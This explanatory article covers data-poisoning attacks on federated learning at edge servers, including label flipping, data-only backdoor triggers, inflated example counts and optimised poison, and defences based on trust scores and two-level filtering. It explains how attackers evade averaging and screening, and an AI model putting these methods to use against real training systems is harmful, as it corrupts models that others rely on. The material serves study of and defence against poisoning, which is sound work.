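# Data poisoning of federated learning in multi-access edge computing, and adaptive trust management as a defence

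## What are federated learning, edge computing and a trust score?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were produced, such as on phones, sensors and vehicles, or on the computers of separate organisations. A central server sends the current model to the participants, which train it on their own data and return only the resulting changes. The server then averages those changes into a new model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three large users: Google, for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard; Apple, for speech recognition in Siri; and the Chinese bank WeBank, for predicting credit risk.

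Federated learning keeps participants' data private, but this means the server relies on data it cannot check. In data poisoning, someone who controls a participating device can falsify its data and let it train as usual, which pushes the shared model towards errors. Adaptive trust management is one family of defences in which the server keeps a trust score for each participant, revises it as training goes on, and gives less influence, or none, to participants that score badly. The setting here is multi-access edge computing, where the server is near a base station and the participants are devices within its range.

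### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name "federated learning" and federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm that most later work starts from. Each participant is called a client, and training proceeds in rounds.

At the start of a round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients, since adding more brings diminishing returns. Many of the paper's experiments use a tenth. The server sends each chosen client the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then runs ordinary training on its own examples, often in several passes, adjusting the parameters to reduce the model's error on them. It sends the adjusted parameters back. The server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the next round begins from that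 average.

Each device trains for a long time before uploading, to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected communication to be the main constraint, because clients would upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, FedAvg reached 85 per cent accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training on pooled data took 99,000 steps.

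Write $w_t$ for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^k$ for the parameters that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ for its number of examples, and $n$ for the total over the clients in the round. FedAvg is then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

The weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the same rule also holds for the changes alone. If $u_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the client's update, then

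$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, u_k .$$

The survey *Decentralized Deep Learning for Multi-Access Edge Computing* (Sun, Ochiai and Esaki, 2021) presents FedAvg in this second form, which is more convenient here because attackers corrupt the update and defenders examine it.

A simple case shows how vulnerable the mean is. A model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, and five clients hold 1,000 training examples between them. Client E appears twice, once as honest and once as malicious.

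| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.010 |
| B | 200 | 0.2 | +0.12 | +0.024 |
| C | 300 | 0.3 | +0.08 | +0.024 |
| D | 200 | 0.2 | +0.11 | +0.022 |
| E, honest | 200 | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.020 |
| E, malicious | 200 | 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.120 |

With an honest E, the contributions sum to +0.100 and the parameter rises to 1.10. With a malicious E, they sum to −0.040 and the parameter falls to 0.96, even though the other four updates are positive. The mean doesn't limit how far one update can move the parameter, so an update of −6.00 from E would have lowered it to −0.12.

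E could also increase its weight by overstating $n_k$, which the server cannot independently check. If it declared 1,000 examples instead of its actual 200, its weight would be 0.56, and the original −0.60 would pull the parameter down to 0.71. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simply capping the amount of data each client may contribute is a highly effective defence against data poisoning. McMahan and colleagues had listed corrupted updates among the practical issues beyond the scope of their work.

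### Unseen data that differ between clients

An engineer who trains a model in the ordinary way can check the dataset for wrong labels and delete them. In federated learning, the examples stay on the client by design, and the server receives only parameters. According to Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, no central authority can validate the data, so a client with mislabelled examples can pass their effect on to everyone.

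It is hard to identify a bad client by its unusual update, because honest clients also send unusual updates when their data differ. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples amount to a random draw from the same pool. In practice, client data are usually non-IID. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and a roadside camera near a school records different traffic from one on a motorway.

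McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. With otherwise identical settings, a network that reached 99 per cent accuracy in 20 rounds on shuffled data needed 229 rounds on the sorted data. Training can also be faster on non-IID data. In the same paper, a model learning to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays reached its target in 41 rounds when each client held the lines of one role, against 192 when the lines were shuffled and shared out equally. McMahan and colleagues attributed this largely to a few roles having very many lines.

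For defence, the slower training matters less than the difficulty of telling honest updates from malicious ones. Suppose client E in the table is honest and holds the only examples of some rare case. Its update could be −0.60 for that reason alone, and the server would receive the same number as from an attacker. Every scoring method has to handle this ambiguity. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026) starts from the premise that statistically unusual updates need not be malicious.

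### Moving the server to the edge

In the original design, the averaging server sits in a distant data centre. Multi-access edge computing (MEC) places computing and storage in the access network, near the devices. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) develops its standards. According to ETSI's *ISG MEC* page, application developers and content providers can run software there much as they would in a cloud, with very low latency, high bandwidth and real-time information about the radio network. Operators can open this edge to authorised third parties, so the company that runs a training job need not own the base station. "Multi-access" covers fixed lines and wireless local networks as well as mobile networks.

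Federated learning usually fits into such a network in one of two ways. In the simpler layout, clients report to one edge server, such as one at a base station, which does all the averaging. In the hierarchical layout, clients report to several edge servers, which report in turn to a cloud server. *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares cloud and edge servers. A cloud server can draw on millions of clients, but communication with it is slow and unpredictable. Sending a model to a nearby edge server takes about as long as computing it, which makes frequent rounds practical, but only the clients in range can contribute, so the model performs worse for lack of data.

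Their hierarchical algorithm is designed to provide both. Each edge server averages its own clients' models after every $\kappa_1$ steps of local training, and the cloud averages the edge servers' models after every $\kappa_2$ edge averages. With $\kappa_1 = 10$ and $\kappa_2 = 5$, for example, the edge servers average every 10 steps and the cloud every 50. Liu and colleagues also showed that, for a fixed number of steps between cloud contacts, more frequent averaging at the edge keeps the result closer to what training on pooled data would give.

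Both levels use the FedAvg weights. Suppose that, of the five clients, A, B and C are under one edge server and D and the malicious E are under another. The first server's mean update is +0.097, from 600 examples, and the second's is −0.245, from 400. If the cloud averages these immediately, it gets 0.6 × 0.097 − 0.4 × 0.245 = −0.040, the same as before. Until it does, however, the second server's clients work with a parameter of 0.755, far below the 0.96 that the whole group would have shared. The extra layer does not change the attacker's weight in the final average, but it concentrates the harm among the clients of one edge server until the cloud averages the updates.

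The groups of devices can be small. In *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025), Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues simulated ten devices in vehicles moving through a grid of streets, with two base stations each covering a 300-metre radius. The devices jointly trained a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic.

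### The threat model

A poisoning result is hard to interpret without its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do. Most studies assume that the server is honest and that attacks come from clients. Sun and colleagues explain that operators usually secure the server well and encrypt its links, while edge devices have weaker defences. An attacker can enrol their own devices, break into other people's or, as Tolpegin and colleagues add, bribe the owners. Beyond this, studies differ on four points.

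Poisoning attacks differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen classes, which makes it harder to notice. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs that carry a pattern the attacker has chosen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that ordinary performance measures usually reveal untargeted attacks, because the drop in accuracy is large. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker can settle for a small drop, because an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy cannot tell that it would otherwise have reached 85. Their argument seems the stronger one for federated learning, where the operator rarely has a clean model to compare with.

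The share of clients an attacker controls varies most between studies. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed 20 to 50 per cent. On Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25 per cent would mean 250 million phones. They put the practical ceiling at 0.1 per cent for attackers who falsify data and 0.01 per cent for attackers who alter updates. At 0.1 per cent, with 50 clients in a round, a malicious client would appear in about one round out of twenty. But these ceilings come from systems with thousands to billions of clients. Where an edge server has ten devices in range, a single compromised device is already 10 per cent, so the low figures cannot be assumed to apply to MEC.

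Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST separates white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none, with grey-box attackers in between. In federated learning, an attacker's knowledge depends largely on how much of the device they control. Every client in a round receives the current model, so an attacker who controls the client's software can read it, while one who only feeds the device false data cannot. Either attacker may know the server's averaging rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues reject as impractical the assumption that an attacker can access all the other clients' data.

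An attacker can alter either the data or the update. In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies training examples, most simply by giving them wrong labels (label flipping). Ordinary training on these examples then produces a harmful update. Tolpegin and colleagues stress that the attacker does not need to know the model, tamper with software or have any particular expertise. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly.

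Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning, because a data poisoner can send only the updates that training on some set of examples would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function max(x, y). Its gradient, the quantity that training uses to adjust parameters, is always 0 or 1 for either input, whatever the data, whereas a model poisoner can report any number. They also tested both attacks against plain averaging on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split by writer. Data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients cut accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent, while model poisoning by 0.01 per cent of clients cut it to 73.4 per cent. They call plain averaging highly robust on the basis of such results, but that description fits the data poisoning result better than the model poisoning one. Model poisoning is also much harder to carry out, because the attacker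 must break into each device and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often.

### Trust scores, zero trust and two meanings of "adaptive"

FedAvg keeps no record of how clients behaved in earlier rounds, so a client that sent a very harmful update in the last round still has its full weight in the next. A trust score, which some papers call reputation, provides this record as a number that the server keeps for each client, summarising how reliable its contributions have been. The server can use the score to scale the client's influence (weighting) or to leave out its update (exclusion).

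*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a framework for federated learning without a fixed central server, has weighting in its plainest form. It multiplies each client's number of examples by its score $r_k$, so that the weight becomes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k r_k}{\sum_j n_j r_j}.$$

If A, B, C and D in the table have a trust score of 1 and the malicious E has a score of 0.1, E's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.024 and the parameter rises to 1.083, close to the honest result. Excluding E gives exactly 1.10, so exclusion looks better as long as the score is right. But if E is an honest client with rare data, exclusion removes the influence of those data on the model, while weighting keeps a little of it. The experiments in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* support this. Weighting by trust reduced the attackers' influence but still let their updates in, while screening kept updates out but made the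 model measurably worse when client data differed strongly.

Trust scoring also reduces privacy, because each score must be attached to a lasting identity. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that FedAvg does not require the sender's identity, so clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor.

Papers on trust scoring often invoke zero trust, a network security principle. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* defines it by the premise that "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". A device is not trusted just because it is inside the organisation's own network, and access decisions can draw on its past behaviour. NIST contrasts this with an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted throughout the boarding area. A server that checks a client's identity once and then averages whatever updates the client sends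 works like the airport. However, NIST wrote its guidance about access to data and services. A device can prove its identity and run untouched software while training on false labels, so a zero-trust design for federated learning has to judge the updates as well.

In this literature, "adaptive" can describe either the defence or the attacker. In an adaptive defence, the server changes its scores, its thresholds or the balance between recent and older evidence as training goes on. An adaptive attacker knows or infers the defence and adjusts the attack to it. The attacker can do this without controlling the client's software. For example, Shejwalkar and colleagues designed a data-poisoning attack that adjusts the amount of mislabelled data until the resulting update gets past the server's rule. If the trust scores in an experiment change every round but the attacker flips the same labels throughout,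 the defence is adaptive and the attacker is not.

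## How can a client poison the model by changing only its training data?

The simplest way is label flipping, in which the client changes the labels on its data but leaves the images or sensor readings as they are. In a backdoor attack, the client also adds a small pattern to some of the images or readings. In more elaborate attacks, it calculates which false data would do the most harm.

### From a false label to a wrong prediction

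The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training compares these probabilities with the label. For an example with label $y$, the gradient of the usual loss function (cross-entropy) with respect to the score $z_c$ of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - [y = c],$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and the bracket is 1 if $c$ is the label and 0 otherwise. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score of the class named in the label rises and the others fall, whether or not the label is true. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, write out the same step for the layer's parameters. The gradient for each class's weights is the difference above multiplied by the example's features, which are the numbers that the earlier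 layers compute from the image. A false label on one image therefore also affects predictions for other images with similar features.

Suppose five roadside cameras train a model to tell cars, lorries and buses apart. Each camera has one image of a car, all five images have identical features, and the cameras' updates count equally. The current model gives each image a probability of 0.7 for car, 0.2 for lorry and 0.1 for bus. Four cameras label their images "car", and the malicious fifth labels its image "lorry". To keep the arithmetic short, training adjusts only one constant per class, which the model adds to that class's score. With a step size of 1, one training step changes the constants as follows.

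| Class | Probability now | Change with label "car" | Change with label "lorry" | Mean of four honest clients and one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.10 |
| Lorry | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.00 |
| Bus | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 |

The malicious client's changes are larger than an honest client's because the prediction is further from the false label than from the true one. With one attacker, the car's lead over the lorry grows by 0.1, compared with the 0.5 it would have grown by with five honest clients.

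The shared model still moves in the right direction, but it stops early. Once the probabilities reach 0.8 for car and 0.2 for lorry, each honest client raises the car's constant by 0.2 and the malicious client lowers it by 0.8, so the mean change is zero. If a share $q$ of the car images carry the label "lorry", this small model settles at a probability of $q$ for lorry, so it predicts "lorry" for a car only when $q$ exceeds one half. Perifanis and Pavlidis similarly argue that averaging favours the false label only when most of the class's pooled examples carry it.

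Real networks can fail with a smaller share of attackers. A small change to the model is enough to misclassify a car that already looks rather like a lorry. Clients also take many local training steps before the server averages their updates, and a server that picks only a few clients per round will sometimes pick mostly attackers.

### Flipping one class or all of them

Tolpegin and colleagues studied the narrow form of the attack. The attacker chooses a source class and a target class, and every malicious client relabels all its source examples as the target, for instance dogs as cats. This lowers the recall of the source class, which is the share of dogs in a test set that the model recognises as dogs. *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ovi and Gangopadhyay, 2025) also measures the precision of the target class, which is the share of the model's "cat" predictions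 that are right. Precision falls because the model labels the missed dogs as cats.

The narrow attack is hard to detect from overall accuracy. With ten classes of equal size, misclassifying every example of one class lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and with a hundred classes by at most one. In Ovi and Gangopadhyay's simulations on CIFAR-10, with 50 per cent of clients malicious, source-class recall fell by 0.65 and target-class precision by 0.24, while accuracy fell by only 0.06.

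The broad form of label flipping changes the labels of every class. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes replacing labels at random and reversing their order, so that with ten classes, class 0 becomes class 9. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) moves each label to the next class, and *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) swaps the classes in pairs. These rules harm every class, so overall accuracy is the natural measure. Measuring either accuracy or recall requires correctly labelled test examples, and recall requires enough of them in every class.

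### The 2020 experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues

Tolpegin and colleagues divided two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients and averaged their models without any defence. The share of malicious clients ranged from 2 to 50 per cent, and the main results are means over ten runs. When the attackers relabelled dog images as cats, recall for the dog class fell as follows.

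| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall lost for dogs (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

At 40 per cent, the model classified no dogs correctly, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. Better accuracy on cats offset part of the loss on dogs, the source class, because a model that predicts "cat" more often also labels more of the real cats correctly.

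Client sampling helps explain why the damage climbs so steeply. Attackers make up a majority of a round's five clients in about 0.5 per cent of rounds when five of the 50 clients are malicious, but in about 31 per cent when 20 are.

Damage also varied with the data. With 30 per cent of clients malicious, recall for dogs fell to 19.7 per cent, while on Fashion-MNIST recall for coats relabelled as shirts was still 58.2 per cent. The classes that the model already confused were often not the most vulnerable. The clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds often did more damage. An attacker therefore can't identify the weakest pair of classes just from a clean model's errors.

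The most useful result for defence is that the model recovered when malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds. Recall rose again soon after they left, and the final model was about as good as one trained without attackers, though a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed another 50 to 100 rounds to get there. The worked example suggests that this happens because each honest example corrects the model more strongly the further it has drifted from the true label. If the probability of "car" has fallen to 0.1, an honest camera raises the car's constant by 0.9 in one step, and once the attacker has left, no malicious update counteracts that change.

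When the attack began at round 75 instead, recall swung sharply from round to round, depending on how many malicious clients the server picked. Adding three or four attackers between rounds could cut recall by 40 to 60 points, and a similar decrease could restore it. If the last round included at least one malicious client, the final model's source-class recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none.

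An attacker can improve these odds by being available more often than honest clients. Google's Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and on wi-fi, so devices that an attacker keeps plugged in all day would face less competition for a place in each training round. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this for attacks after round 75. Higher availability led to recall losses of more than 20 points when at least 10 per cent of clients were malicious.

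Mapakshi and colleagues later tested how the timing of the broad attack affects a range of models, from logistic regression to neural networks. They too found the most damage when attackers were active throughout training or in its later rounds. A server that checks new clients closely and relaxes those checks as training settles would therefore be poorly protected in the rounds when flipped labels do the most harm.

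### How damage grows with the attackers' share

Rahman and colleagues measured the broad attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, all of which took part in each of 100 rounds. The clients' mixes of classes differed moderately. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging with equal weights. Its third column is the product of the first two, and is approximate because the clients held different amounts of data.

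| Malicious clients | Labels each one flips | Share of all labels flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | 10% | 74.3% |
| 40% | a quarter | 10% | 73.6% |
| 40% | half | 20% | 71.9% |
| 30% | all | 30% | 61.0% |
| 40% | all | 40% | 44.2% |

Accuracy stays flat at low levels of poisoning and then falls. When 10 per cent of clients were malicious, the attack had little effect, since a defence that excluded every attacker reached 74.1 per cent accuracy, no better than plain averaging. As the share of changed labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, accuracy dropped by nearly 28 percentage points.

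The two rows with partial flips probably slightly understate the harm this attack can do. In those runs, each malicious client flipped the labels of a new random set of examples every round, so an image with a false label in one round often had its true label in the next, which partly reversed the effect of the false one. Keeping the same false labels in every round might do more harm.

The result for 40 per cent also shows the limits of the worked example, in which the model learns the true labels as long as they are in the majority. On MNIST, with 100 clients and 40 per cent of them flipping all their labels, plain averaging reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, although the same network can exceed 98 per cent. Nearly all the errors were the attackers' chosen labels. The asymmetry in the first table is a likely reason. A malicious client starts each round from a model whose predictions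 don't match its labels, so it has to change the model more than an honest client does, and several passes over the data give it time to do so.

An attacker can produce the same share of false labels with many clients that each flip a few or a few clients that each flip many. For example, 8 per cent of all labels are false whether 40 per cent of clients each flip 20 per cent of their labels or 20 per cent of clients each flip 40 per cent. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024). They tested seven types of model, varying both the share of clients that flipped labels and the share of labels each one flipped from 10 to 100 per cent. Logistic regression suffered more from a few clients that flipped many labels, while a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural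 network, suffered more from many clients that flipped few. A support vector classifier showed almost no difference. The neural network result is more worrying for a server that examines clients individually, because each malicious client's update is only slightly wrong.

The number of malicious clients can be a misleading guide to the damage they will do when clients hold different data. In the one-class attack of Perifanis and Pavlidis, three malicious clients out of ten did damage because they held 64 per cent of the source class, while five did none because they held only 21 per cent. Such concentration could plausibly occur at an edge server with ten devices in range. Weighting clients by how much data they hold can make the problem worse. In a test by Rahman and colleagues with strongly skewed data and 40 per cent of clients malicious, the model gave the attackers' chosen label to 21.4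 per cent of test images under the usual FedAvg weights and 18.7 per cent under equal weights. They attribute the difference to attackers with large datasets having more influence, though three runs are few for a gap of that size.

*Back to the Drawing Board* found that data poisoning by 0.1 per cent of clients lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by only two points. A review of the field, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), reports the argument that averaging can dilute false labels until they have little effect. The measurements above are compatible with this, because nearly all of them poisoned at least 10 per cent of clients. Dilution works well while attackers are rare but fails once they supply a third or more of the data. How serious a threat label flipping poses to a system therefore depends mostly on how many of its clients an attacker could realistically control.

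### Backdoors through data alone

Honest examples of the same class counteract flipped labels, but a backdoor mostly avoids this problem. In the basic version, which Zhang and colleagues trace to an attack called BadNets, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and labels them as one target class. Ordinary training then teaches the model to link the pattern to that label. Honest clients have no images with the pattern, so their data do little to contradict the link, and the model still classifies images without the pattern as usual.

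Perifanis and Pavlidis measured how well poisoning works when malicious clients change only their data and follow the training procedure exactly. Ten clients refined a classifier of simple sketches over 50 rounds. Each malicious client added a white pattern to the corner of a fifth of its drawings and relabelled them "donut". The success rate below is the share of non-donut test drawings that the final model classified as donuts when the pattern was added.

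| Malicious clients | Share of all training drawings with the pattern | Success rate | Accuracy on clean drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

Five clients had achieved nothing by flipping labels, but when they planted a backdoor instead, it had a success rate of 31.3 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. No operator would notice the attack from accuracy alone. But even with every client malicious, the backdoor failed on about 45 per cent of the drawings that carried the pattern.

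These figures may understate the danger. Training changed only the network's last layer, so the model could detect the pattern only through features that the fixed layers already computed. Success rates were also still rising when the experiment ended; with five malicious clients, the rate rose from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent over the last ten rounds. However, each setting ran only once, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

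Many published backdoor attacks on federated learning are stronger because they do more than change data. Zhang and colleagues class these as hybrid attacks. In one, several clients each train on a different piece of the trigger pattern and enlarge their updates before sending them. Another replaces the artificial pattern with rare natural examples, such as digits from historical documents for a model that normally reads modern handwriting, and constrains training so that the update stays within a size limit. An attacker who can only feed false data to a device cannot enlarge updates or constrain training, so success rates for hybrid attacks are weak evidence of what that attacker could achieve.

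### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

Label flipping and simple backdoors follow a fixed rule, with no guarantee that the rule is the most harmful one available. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, asked what the best possible poison would be. Write $D$ for the clean data, $\hat{D}$ for the data that the attacker adds, and $w$ for the model's parameters. In simplified form, the attacker's problem is

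$$\max_{\hat{D}} \; L_{\text{target}}\big(w^*(\hat{D})\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\hat{D}) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}\big(w;\, D \cup \hat{D}\big).$$

This is a bilevel problem. The lower level, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. The upper level, on the left, chooses the poison that maximizes the error of those parameters on the attacker's target.

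Choosing effective poison is difficult because the attacker can influence the model only through training, and no simple formula gives the effect of a change in the poisoned data on the trained model. The paper's method, AT2FL, estimates this effect from the conditions that a trained model must satisfy. It then improves the poisoned data in small steps, changing the examples' features but keeping their labels fixed.

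The paper applies this to federated multi-task learning, in which each client has its own model and training also estimates how the clients' models relate. In this setting, an attacker can target a client directly, by poisoning its data, or indirectly, by poisoning other clients' data, which affects the target through the shared training. A hybrid attack does both. In tests on real datasets, the models were very sensitive to both direct and indirect attacks. FedAvg trains only one shared model, so any poisoned client can harm all the others.

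A strong objection to treating the optimum as a practical threat is that the lower level contains everyone's data, while a malicious client, as Tolpegin and colleagues point out, can see and change only its own. They conclude that attacks which craft the best poison by studying the whole training distribution do not carry over to federated learning. An attacker could guess the missing data, but the accuracy of the guess would then limit how well the attack works.

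The formulation is still useful to a defender because it shows that false data can do at least as much damage as flipped labels. Later attacks have gone beyond label flipping to do more damage. *PCDM* (2026), for example, uses a generative model to produce poisoned data for wireless devices with limited computing power, and reports more damage with fewer visible anomalies than earlier attacks.

### Weaker than model poisoning, but harder to recognise

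*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) describes an attacker confined to the datasets on its devices as much weaker than one who writes the updates directly.

Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning partly because a false label pushes the model hard only while the model gives that label a low probability. In the worked example, once the probability of "lorry" reaches 0.9, the malicious camera raises the lorry's constant by just 0.1 per step, while the honest cameras push back with nearly full force. A model poisoner, by contrast, can send the same large update in every round. Some model poisoners also use information that a data poisoner lacks. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who eavesdrop on honest updates, or pool their knowledge, and then compute a harmful update that stays close to the honest ones.

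For these reasons *Decoding FL Defenses* concentrates its evaluation on model poisoning. But a defence that stops model poisoning does not necessarily stop data poisoning, even though data poisoning is the weaker attack. Rahman and colleagues note that rules that limit unusually large updates may do little against label flipping, because it can produce updates of ordinary size. Much of a malicious client's data may also be correct. In the backdoor experiment above, four fifths of each attacker's drawings were unaltered, and these produced the same kind of update as other clients' drawings.

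A gradient depends on an example's features and label, neither of which shows whether the label is true. For example, most of the lorries outside a depot might be small vans that look much like cars. An honest camera there would correctly label them "lorry", but its update may closely resemble that of a camera that mislabels cars as lorries.

Malicious updates are easier to detect when honest clients have similar data. Tolpegin and colleagues could separate malicious updates from honest ones by examining the last-layer parameters for the source class, even when only 2 per cent of clients were malicious. But they had distributed the data randomly among clients, so the honest updates were much alike. When clients' data differ, honest updates vary more, which can make malicious ones harder to distinguish.

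A defence can also mistake honest clients for attackers. Rahman and colleagues tested a simple check in which each client reports how accurately the shared model predicts its own labels. A client with flipped labels reports low accuracy, but so does an honest client that holds mostly difficult classes. With strongly skewed data and no attackers, the check excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, and accuracy fell to 16.3 per cent. Plain averaging on equally skewed data reached 43.8 per cent even with 40 per cent of the clients flipping every label.

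## What does an edge network change for attacker and defender?

In a hierarchical network, both the edge servers and the cloud can check for poisoning. An edge server receives every update from its own clients, but it may have only ten clients. The cloud receives contributions from the whole network, but only as averages.

In the earlier example with five clients, the cloud receives an average of +0.097 from the first edge server and −0.245 from the second. It cannot tell from the second average whether one honest client sent +0.11 and a malicious one sent −0.60, as happens in the example, or two honest clients with unusual data both sent −0.245. If the cloud leaves out the second server, it loses D's honest update along with E's malicious one.

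### Spread out or concentrated

Suppose an edge server has ten clients of equal weight, nine sending +0.10 and one sending −0.60. The malicious update is 0.70 below the others, which is easy to detect at the edge server. The average sent to the cloud is +0.03, only 0.07 below the average if all ten were honest. Honest averages also vary less than single updates, by a factor of about 3.2 for ten clients whose data vary independently. Relative to ordinary variation, the attacker therefore stands out about a third as much in the cloud as at the edge server. With five attackers in the same group, the average drops to −0.25 and the group stands out clearly in the cloud, but the edge server no longer has an honest majority to compare them with.

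Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*. They scored edge servers on four measures of how far their models differed, and compared attacks confined to one region with attacks spread across the network. A hierarchy with two layers of edge servers withstood regional attacks well, but its extra averaging hid the signs of distributed ones. The attacks were severe, with half of the clients or edge servers malicious, according to the account of these experiments in *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* (Alqattan, 2025).

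An attacker who takes over an edge server can choose the update it submits, without having to hide among its clients. In the example, the second server has a weight of 0.4, twice E's own, and whoever controls it can discard D's update and submit any number. Checks at the edge are then useless because the attacker runs them. Hardware attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running, could reduce this risk.

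Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, tested compromised edge servers as well as malicious clients. They simulated 100 clients under 20 regional edge servers, with and without another layer of four servers below the cloud. When up to ten regional servers reversed the signs of their model's parameters, the error rate of the single-layer hierarchy rose by at most 0.4 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by 3 to 4 per cent on CIFAR-10. These small increases are hard to reconcile with plain averaging, because if ten of 20 equally weighted servers reversed every parameter, the two halves would almost cancel out and leave a useless model. The attack was probably more limited than its description suggests, so the result is only weak evidence that a compromised edge server does little harm.

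Their results for malicious clients fit the earlier findings better. When ten of the 100 clients flipped labels at random, the error on MNIST rose by only 0.2 per cent. Backdoors succeeded more often as the hierarchy grew deeper, and more often still when the malicious clients were in areas covered by two edge servers. A client there can connect to both, which gives it more chances to take part. The effect of depth is less certain because the deeper hierarchies also trained for longer, which gave the model more time to learn the backdoor. Over the same 20 cloud rounds, regional servers completed 40 rounds with one edge layer and 120 with two.

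Label flipping did much more damage in Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*. Their model detects intrusions in networks of connected devices and is 95 per cent accurate without an attack. A small number of malicious clients reduced its accuracy by 10.53 per cent, to about 85 per cent, and most of the errors fell on the classes they targeted. Those classes probably made up a large part of the traffic, because errors on them lowered overall accuracy so much. Such errors can let intrusions through. Their defence identified every malicious client and restored accuracy to 95 per cent, which suggests that it excluded few honest clients whose data mattered.

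### Filtering at both levels

*SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) is a defence with one filter at the edge and another in the cloud. Each edge server measures the distance between every client's model and the current global model. It removes the most distant clients, as many as it expects to be malicious, and picks participants at random from the rest. With ten clients, three expected attackers and three places, it drops the three most distant clients and draws three of the remaining seven. The random draw gives clients with somewhat unusual data a better chance of being picked than they would have if the server always took the closest.

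The cloud then gives each edge server $i$ a merit value $x_i$, which rises with the amount of data $D_i$ behind its model and falls with the distance $b_i$ between that model and the global one:

$$x_i = \frac{D_i}{\min_j D_j} \cdot \frac{\max_j b_j}{b_i}.$$

The defence chooses the weights $w_i$ that maximise $\sum_i x_i \log(1+w_i)$, where $x_i$ is the merit value of server $i$, with a fixed total weight $\tau$ and a minimum weight $\zeta$ for each server. Suppose three edge servers have equal data and distances of 1, 1 and 4, the total weight is 3 and the minimum is 0.1. Their merit values are 4, 4 and 1. The two nearer servers get 1.45 each and the distant server gets the minimum of 0.1, which reduces the distant server's share of the average from a third to about 3 per cent.

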